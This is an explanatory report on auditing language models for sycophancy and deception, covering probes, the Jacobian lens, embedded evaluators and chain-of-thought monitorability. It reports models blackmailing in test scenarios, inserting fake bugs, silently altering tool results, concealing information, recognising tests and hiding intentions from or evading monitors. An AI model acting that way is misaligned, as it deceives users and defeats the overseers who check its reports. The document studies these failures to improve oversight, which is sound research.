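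The successful tools also need more control than most people have over a commercial model. A ChatGPT user can't write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format. An auditor limited to an ordinary chat window is in the same position as the agent with no extra tool, which failed in almost two thirds of runs. "Black-box access" can mean access with or without these controls, so agreements that use the term should specify whether the auditor will have them.

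Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a separate blind audit in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. White-box access may therefore matter more for some faults than for others.

The studies support Casper and colleagues' conclusion that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, but they give less support to their emphasis on weights. Black-box methods missed many planted behaviours, and white-box tools did not reliably find those behaviours either. The strongest evidence for wider access concerns training data, which Casper and colleagues class as "outside-the-box" information. Access to this data apparently decided the outcome of Anthropic's game, although the data there contained an explanation of the fault.

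### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on a narrow set of examples leaves a small, recognisable mark on a model's activations. Ordinary training might spread a bad tendency more widely and make it harder to recognise.

The document-trained models are particularly artificial because they were trained on thousands of descriptions of their own fault. Most sycophancy probably develops because training rewards agreeable replies. The conversation-trained models are closer to that case because they learned from examples of the behaviour, and they were also harder to audit. The success rate of over 80% for assisted text completion is therefore a poor guide to how often auditors would find a fault that developed naturally.

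Planted behaviours may be harder to find than accidental ones in one respect, because their makers trained the models not to reveal them. Developers have no obvious reason to do this with an accidental fault. The GPT-4o update, for example, was openly sycophantic, and users noticed within days. A model could still learn concealment by accident if its training penalised admitting bad behaviour more than the behaviour itself.

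Anthropic's game is more realistic in one way, because the model applied what it had learned to errors it had not practised exploiting. A natural tendency to please might also appear in situations nobody trained for. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types of model, because nobody knows which type will most resemble future faulty models.

### What outside evaluators can see now

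For most of the past few years, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. During internal testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, a breach that no test of a finished model could have prevented. Apollo adds that safety depends on both the model and how the company monitors it and responds to warnings.

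In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company with access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The arrangements so far differ considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity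 organisation SecureBio, investigate narrower questions and need approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its four agreements in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from thezvi, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' own announcements.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Access or duration |
|---|---|---|
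| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Saved versions, records of training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
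| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, whose staff are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project most relevant to covert manipulation. An outsider reviewing OpenAI's tests might notice a gap like the one that let sycophancy go undetected in April 2025. METR and Apollo will have much of the access that the losing team in Anthropic's auditing game lacked. METR could also use saved versions from different stages of training to compare a model before and after a change.

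Critics say that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews are important because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have overlooked. An interview might reveal doubts like those some OpenAI testers had about the GPT-4o update.

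OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. But thezvi reports that Apollo can publish information from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

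Redactions can leave readers with conclusions they can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. He also said the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluator programme. An audit of sycophancy or manipulation might need fewer such redactions, since a test conversation usually reveals less about how to build a model.

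Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to follow that advice, because the programmes are voluntary.

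## What do a model's internal activations show that its answers do not?

An auditor with white-box access can record a model's activations, but these are just numbers, often thousands per token at every layer. To use them as evidence, the auditor has to work out which patterns go with sycophancy, deception or some other property.

Developers have a growing reason to examine models' internal activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what led to an answer.

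### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for sycophancy, researchers collect a model's answers and label each one as sycophantic (1) or not (0). They also record the activations at a chosen layer as the model writes each answer. These form a list of numbers, *h*. A program then learns a weight for every number in the list, *w*, and a single constant, *b*. These weights belong to the probe and are separate from the model's own. The probe's score for an answer is:

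σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until sycophantic examples score close to 1 and the others close to 0.

Two activations are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the probe has learned the weights (2, −1) and the constant −1. For an answer with activations (1.5, 0.5), the calculation is:

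2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82

For an answer with activations (0.5, 1.0), the total is −1 and the score is about 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the answer that scored 0.82 but not this one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the probe miss more sycophantic answers.

### Testing for cause

A probe can accurately identify sycophantic answers without detecting anything that makes the model sycophantic, so high accuracy shows only a correlation. If the users in the sycophantic examples happened to write longer messages, the probe might learn to recognise long messages. It can also pick up information in the activations that plays no part in producing the answer.

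Researchers test for cause with steering, which means changing the activations while the model is writing. They often add or subtract a multiple of the probe's weights, which define a direction in the space of possible activations. Subtracting half of the weights from the activations of the flagged answer gives:

(1.5, 0.5) − 0.5 × (2, −1) = (0.5, 1.0)

Changing the activations along the probe's direction lowers the probe's score from 0.82 to 0.27, but this follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence that the direction affects the model's answers. Researchers need to check whether the model also stops giving in to the user. They also need to try a random direction, because any disturbance to the activations might change the answer.

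A probe finds only the property that its labels describe, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. The autoencoder learns to convert activations into a longer list of features, almost all of which are zero at any moment, and to rebuild the original activations from that list. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and name it, for example "flattery". The name is their interpretation, and the feature may also respond to things they haven't noticed. Researchers can also use features to steer the model, as Anthropic's researchers did to show why a model added chocolate to its recipes.

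### Three studies of sycophancy

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They asked the models factual questions from the TruthfulQA dataset and politely expressed doubt about each answer. They then trained probes to recognise conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer.

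The probes used activations from the model's attention heads, MLP blocks and residual stream. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. MLP blocks then transform the numbers at each token. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads and adds to.

On Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate, but steering with it did not reduce sycophancy. The table shows the share of correct answers that each model abandoned.

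| Change to the model | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe's direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe's direction in MLP blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe's direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering the attention heads worked best on both models. The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the opening of the model's reply, which may explain why steering them helped. But steering in a random direction also lowered Llama's rate by 9 points, so about a third of its 26.7-point improvement may have nothing to do with sycophancy.

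Gemma's improvement is less certain than Llama's. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it. Chance could easily produce that difference. Llama would have abandoned 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

Genadi and colleagues also tried steering Gemma along a direction that earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness. Gemma's answers became more accurate, but it was no less likely to give in when the user objected. A detector for false statements might therefore detect sycophancy poorly.

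The probe's 99.6% accuracy may not mean that it found anything the answers don't already show. In the paper's sample conversations, the sycophantic reply begins "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and apologises, while the other politely disagrees, so a program that only looked for apologies might also do well.

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, compared probes with a program that used only the words. He tested four open-weight models that write out their reasoning, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In each conversation, the user described a personal connection to a school science question, then suggested a wrong answer. One user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the answer to a question about tectonic plate boundaries. The model initially favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but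 switched when its reasoning mentioned the village.

To find the sentence responsible for such a switch, Duszenko had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. Suppose that 16 of the 20 completions are correct without the sentence and only 5 are correct with it. The sentence has lowered the success rate by:

80% − 25% = 55 percentage points

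Duszenko called a sentence a "sycophantic anchor" if it lowered the rate by at least 50 points. These labels are based on each sentence's effect on the answer, so assigning them did not require guessing what the model intended.

The probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer with 73.8% to 84.6% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two kinds of sentence, so guessing would give 50%. In a related test, accuracy was 55.1% to 68.3% at the end of the user's prompt and rose by 8.5 to 17.8 points by the end of the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. That seems right for most of the signal, but 68.3% is well above chance, so some of the signal was already present in that model before the reasoning began.

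The next table compares the probes with the program that used only word frequencies. For this comparison, Duszenko counted sentences that changed the success rate by at least 20 points.

| Model | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The Llama model's activations clearly gave the probe information that the word counts did not, but on Falcon the word counts were better evidence than the activations. Duszenko suggests that Falcon stores the missing information in a separate memory that his probes did not read. This is possible, but he did not test it, and his figures for Falcon conflict. He reports 79.3% accuracy at layer 34 in one table but describes that layer as no better than chance in the discussion.

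O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used a probe to find the neurons (individual units in the MLP blocks) most closely associated with sycophancy in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They trained the probe on sparse autoencoder features from the models, then fine-tuned only the roughly 3% of neurons they had selected, to make the models less sycophantic. The table shows how often each model preferred a sycophantic answer to a neutral one.

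| Subject | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

The paper's text reports a decrease on all three subjects, but sycophancy on political questions rose considerably. Both models also became slightly more accepting of delusional statements, and that test is perhaps the closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025. The smaller model's scores of about 50% match random guessing between two answers, so the repair may have damaged its judgement rather than made it more honest.

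The study is also weak evidence about detection. O'Brien and colleagues report their sparse autoencoder probe's accuracy as 93% to 100% in one passage and about 80% in another. Neurons chosen with a probe on the raw activations gave broadly similar results after fine-tuning, so the sparse autoencoder had no clear advantage.

### Turning activations into words

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens lists words that the model is disposed to write, now or later, even if it never writes them.

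The researchers first calculate how a small change in one layer's activations affects the final layer. They average this effect over 1,000 varied prompts, so that the result doesn't depend on any one conversation. For activations *h* from a new conversation, and leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then calculates:

word scores = U × (J × h)

*J* is the table of average effects, and *U* is the table the model already uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The researchers read the tokens with the highest scores.

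Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests whether the patterns behind these words affect the answer. Researchers asked Claude to choose a sport silently and then name it. "Soccer" was at the top of the list before Claude answered. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with an equally strong pattern for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". This shows that the pattern affected the answer and did not just accompany it.

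Gurnee and colleagues then applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Claude had written anything, the highest-scoring words included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments connected with tests and fiction, Claude's reasoning identified the situation as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

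The result supports earlier evidence that recognising a test contributed to this model's good behaviour. Claude still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs, often explaining that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was not the only reason. Removing 28 patterns may also have disturbed the model in other ways, as a random direction affected Llama.

The lens also gave suggestive results on Claude Opus 4.6 during its pre-release audit. In one case, the model could not find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one. "Panic" scored highly when it changed course, and "fake" scored highly before any word about deception appeared in its text. In another case, the model replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so, and "secret" appeared in the lens output just after the wrong result.

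These cases came from audits in which the model had misbehaved. They show that relevant words can accompany misbehaviour, but not how often the same words appear when the model does nothing wrong. Anyone deploying a detector would need to know that rate, because even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them over millions of conversations.

Models with planted faults allow a better comparison. Gurnee and colleagues examined the model from Anthropic's auditing game, a model that had learned a hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" scored highly even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, but they did not appear in a comparison model without that objective.

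Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began replying to ordinary coding requests, the words "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" scored highly, which almost never happened with a normal model. However, many of these words were already present after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning on coding tasks. They may partly reflect what the model had learned about cheating rather than a plan to cheat.

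Single words also leave out how ideas are related. "User", "trick" and "suspicious" could describe a plan to trick the user or a suspicion that the user is trying to trick the model.

A natural language autoencoder avoids this limitation by producing full descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe activations in English and another to rebuild the activations from the description. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, researchers cannot check a description directly because they don't know what the activations mean, so they check how well the second copy rebuilds the activations.

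Training rewards accurate rebuilding, but that doesn't guarantee that every detail in the description is true. Still, the method found cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test without writing that it had. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the research, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations.

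Auditing agents given these descriptions also did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Some succeeded without the model's training data, which the winning teams in Anthropic's auditing game had. This result comes from one benchmark, however, and other white-box tools had mixed results in AuditBench.

### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic has used several of these methods to assess models before release, and its researchers have sometimes interpreted the same event differently. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an agent gave the model fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Claude didn't mention this to the user and instead made up news of progress in the field.

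*Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (dave-engineer.pages.dev, 2025) describes an analysis by Anthropic, which found that the model internally represented the omission as concealment or deception. Gurnee and colleagues examined the same conversation and found high-scoring words that included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". They concluded that the model had identified the results as a prompt injection, an attempt to control it through text it was reading.

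Both interpretations could be correct, since a model can identify a result as fake and still hide it from the user. But they suggest different remedies. A developer worried about concealment would want the model to report what it found, while one worried about prompt injection would be pleased that it distrusted the results. Suspicion of an attack also doesn't explain why Claude invented good news.

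Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using sparse autoencoder features and "emotion vectors", directions associated with emotions such as desperation. Peiris (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report results from both methods for the episodes most relevant to misalignment. The published findings are consistent both with the view that emotion-like states help to cause bad behaviour and with the view that the emotion vectors reflect the model's broader representation of its situation. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes of strategic concealment, for which Anthropic reported only the features.

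Anthropic has continued to suppress the activations associated with recognising a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that this modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. This may be because the model behaves worse when it treats a situation as real. Alternatively, suspicion about a request may help the model recognise misuse, and suppressing that suspicion would then weaken a useful safeguard.

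The effect on deception was larger for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier models, according to allthings.how. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and released the model without fully resolving the question. A white-box test can reveal a warning sign that behavioural tests miss, but the developer still has to decide what it means and whether to delay a release.

### Looking for manipulation and leaks

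*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, lists features in the model named "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", whose names suggest they could help detect manipulation. Someone would still have to test whether these features become active when the model manipulates a user. The word "manipulation" also scored highly when Opus 4.6 falsified figures in a file, which is deceptive but doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning.

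To test a manipulation probe, researchers would need conversations with reliable labels. These are hard to obtain because, as Akbulut and colleagues found, experts and lay raters often disagree about borderline cases. Researchers could instead compare conversations in which a model has a covert goal with conversations in which it has none. But the probe might then learn to recognise instructions about a covert goal instead of manipulation, so researchers should also include conversations in which the model has a covert goal but uses only fair arguments.

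*Section 4b*, from the same set of notes as *White-Box Interpretability*, describes a feature labelled "security risks/data leaks" that was active while Mythos Preview searched for login details. A developer might use such a feature to detect when an agent is about to take something it shouldn't. But whether information has leaked depends on who receives it, and a record of the outgoing message is usually better evidence of that.

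### How well detectors carry over

All three sycophancy studies used models with 9 billion weights or fewer. Two of them, by Genadi and colleagues and by Duszenko, relied on questions with known answers. A probe trained on such questions, for example about dinosaurs, may not detect sycophancy towards someone describing a troubled marriage.

Genadi and colleagues tested part of this concern by steering their models on two other sets of questions. For Gemma, the share of abandoned answers fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on one set but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on the other. For Llama, steering helped on both sets, but on one of them a simple instruction to be truthful worked slightly better. The effect of steering therefore partly carries over to similar questions, but these tests did not measure how well a probe would detect sycophancy in open-ended advice.

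The Jacobian lens depends less on a particular set of examples, because researchers build it from general text without labelling any behaviour. But someone has to interpret the lists of words it produces, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make sense of some of them.

### Training against a detector

Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever a probe detects deception. The probe may then detect less deception because the model has become more honest, or because the model's activations have changed so that the probe misses the deception.

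A developer can reduce this risk by using a probe without training the model on its scores. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman added a sycophancy probe to the system that scored several replies and chose the best. This reduced sycophancy in several open-weight models. Choosing between replies doesn't train the model to evade the probe, although it can favour replies that the probe scores wrongly. Developers can also keep some detectors out of training and use them only for a final check.

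The Jacobian lens may be harder to evade because Claude depends on the patterns the lens finds. When Anthropic removed the strongest of these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step problems fell to almost zero. A model that needs the patterns to plan a deception might be unable to hide them without planning less well. However, Gurnee and colleagues caution that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour automatically, without using these patterns.

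Training can also change activations and behaviour together. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections about its principles when someone interrupted it. They then tested it without interruptions on progress reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, and words such as "honestly" became more prominent in the lens. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the score rose to 0.22. They could tell the improvement was real because they measured the reports as well as the activations.

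### Intentions and closed models

Researchers can't observe a model's intentions directly, so they have to infer any label for them. Duszenko avoided this problem by measuring how each sentence affected the answer. Researchers can also plant faults in a model so that they know in advance what it has learned. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* points out that someone still has to interpret their features. The two accounts of Opus 4.5's silence about the fake search results show how difficult interpretation can be.

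Outsiders cannot see a closed model's activations, but they can check how the Jacobian lens works because Anthropic has published its code and a demonstration on open-weight models. They cannot simply train a probe on Llama and use it on Claude, however, because activation number 200 in one model has no particular connection to activation number 200 in another. Duszenko leaves the question of whether probes can transfer between models to future research.

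For closed models, the public depends largely on the episodes that developers choose to publish. Peiris identified a comparison missing from Anthropic's analysis, but running it requires the model's activations.

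## Can the model's written reasoning be taken as evidence?

A chain of thought is written in words, so reading it doesn't take the expertise needed to interpret activations. Suppose the model that advised the tenant about her deposit had first written, "The lease says otherwise, but she sounds upset, so I'll agree with her." A reader could see that the answer was sycophantic without asking the question twice or training a probe.

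We have reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Each token becomes part of the input for computing the next one, so the reasoning can hold intermediate results that the answer depends on. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that training favours reasoning that helps the model reach an answer with a high reward. But a model can also write a justification for an answer it would have given anyway, or leave out what determined its answer.

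### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately states what drove the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer:

- prompt → reasoning → answer
- prompt → answer

In faithful reasoning, whatever influences the answer does so through the written text. If the tenant's confidence changes the answer directly while the reasoning discusses only housing law, the reasoning is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds.

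Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can see. The monitor is usually another language model, so measured monitorability depends on how capable the monitor is as well as on what the monitored model writes.

A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without being completely faithful. If a coding agent writes "I'll just hard-code the expected results", a monitor can catch the cheating even if the agent gives a false account of how it thought of the trick.

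### The hint experiment

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by planting a cue and checking whether the model admits to using it:

1. They ask a question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as "I think it's B".
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. They count how many of those cases have reasoning that acknowledges the cue's influence.

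When the cue is the user's own opinion, the first three steps are an ordinary sycophancy test. The fourth step shows how much of the sycophancy someone could detect by reading the reasoning.

In a well-known experiment, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of cue to test whether models acknowledge cues that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged these cues only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit such cues for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

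Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the cue. It found that it did in 7,161 of the 10,276 cases where a written cue had changed the answer:

7,161 ÷ 10,276 = 69.7%

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They also varied by cue.

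| What the cue told the model | Changed answers | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

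Young classes the professor's opinion as the sycophancy cue, although it tests deference to an expert rather than to the user. Models acknowledged this cue less often than they acknowledged using a stolen answer key. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader cue in 96.4% of cases but the professor's opinion in only 24.2%. A monitor that catches cheating well may therefore be much worse at catching sycophancy in the same model.

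The acknowledgement rate for the professor's opinion also depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used a second method that accepted any reasoning containing a phrase such as "the professor said" and sent the remaining cases to three LLM judges. The rate was 97.3% by this method and 53.9% by the first. The models evidently tended to mention the professor's opinion without admitting that they had relied on it.

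Differences in method also make it risky to compare studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its score in Chen and colleagues' work. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model explain the gap. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since Young asked each question only once without a cue. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model first answers correctly, because a model is unlikely to give the suggested wrong answer by chance.

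*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a result that seems more encouraging. It tested models that handle images as well as text, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and labelled the reasoning and the answer separately as sycophantic or not. The average gap between the two rates of sycophancy was only 1.39 percentage points after one message from the user and 0.77 points in longer conversations. But matching labels are a weaker standard than an admission, because reasoning that argues for the user's mistaken view could be labelled sycophantic, like the answer, without ever naming the user as the cause.

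Sycophancy may be hard to spot in a model's reasoning because a user's opinion can affect the answer without helping to solve the problem. This explanation fits results from MonitorBench, a set of monitoring tests, described in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). Monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it.

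Models can also reason unfaithfully when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between a model's answers. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a tendency to say yes may explain both answers better than either argument does. Models trained to reason before answering were more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

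### How well monitors do

Unfaithful reasoning can still help a monitor, and OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds to measure how much. Some plant a cue, as in the hint experiment. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

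OpenAI plots its results with a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves alone. With invented numbers, a monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest runs scores:

0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no honest runs.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning also tended to make models easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, is similarly capable and is easier to monitor. This takes more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

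The main exception was Scruples, a task designed to test whether monitors can detect reasoning about sycophancy. OpenAI found very low monitorability on this task. The evaluations have no separate category for manipulation or data leakage, so good average scores are weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch either.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, improved detection. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying. Detection improved less when the monitor saw only the reply. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that models are not forthcoming with users. An auditor who can question a model but not read its reasoning would therefore miss much of the benefit.

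### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

A developer who finds "she sounds upset, so I'll agree" in a chain of thought might want to penalise such reasoning in training. As with training against a probe, the model might then only learn to stop writing the reason down. In early experiments on monitoring for reward hacking, OpenAI found that strong supervision of the chain of thought could teach models to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave.

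Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the graders that set rewards during training. A grader can then penalise a sycophantic answer, while the reasoning remains available as separate evidence. This protection is imperfect, because a model may still learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-scoring answers.

Developers have also broken this rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had scored the chain of thought during some of its recent models' training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for making the same kind of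 mistake more than once. An outsider reading a closed model's reasoning can't tell whether this has happened unless the developer discloses it.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025 OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability over two large training runs, but warned that much larger runs might cause one. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease". Monitorability was lower at most output lengths even for "full-context" monitors, which see more than the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented earlier models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring, but Astra controls its reasoning better and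 can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

Like Claude Mythos 5.2, Astra can solve harder problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how long humans take on competition maths problems that a model solves half the time without a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's system card, the figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

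AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but the model wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessors and used more phrases with no clear meaning. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice, and made no claim about its overall monitorability. OpenAI says Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. That could be true alongside AISI's findings, but outsiders have less evidence to check such a claim when a model is harder to monitor.

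Future models may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

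### When users see a summary or nothing

Most of these experiments used raw reasoning, which users of the main commercial models rarely see. A summary can leave out even more information. If the raw text reads "the user is a doctor and seems certain, so I'll go with her dose" and the summary reads "checked the recommended dose", the summary omits the only sign of sycophancy, and an outsider can't detect the omission without the original.

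Some products show a model's reasoning to people but not to software. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google displays the full reasoning in the console of its Vertex AI service but gives programs that call the model only a cryptographically signed token. A business could read a few examples of the reasoning but could not automatically monitor it across its customers' conversations.

Summaries can also be missing, as up to 80% were in long simulated cyberattacks when AISI tested Astra. AISI had intended to use these summaries for monitoring, and warned that the gaps could undermine this if they persist in deployment.

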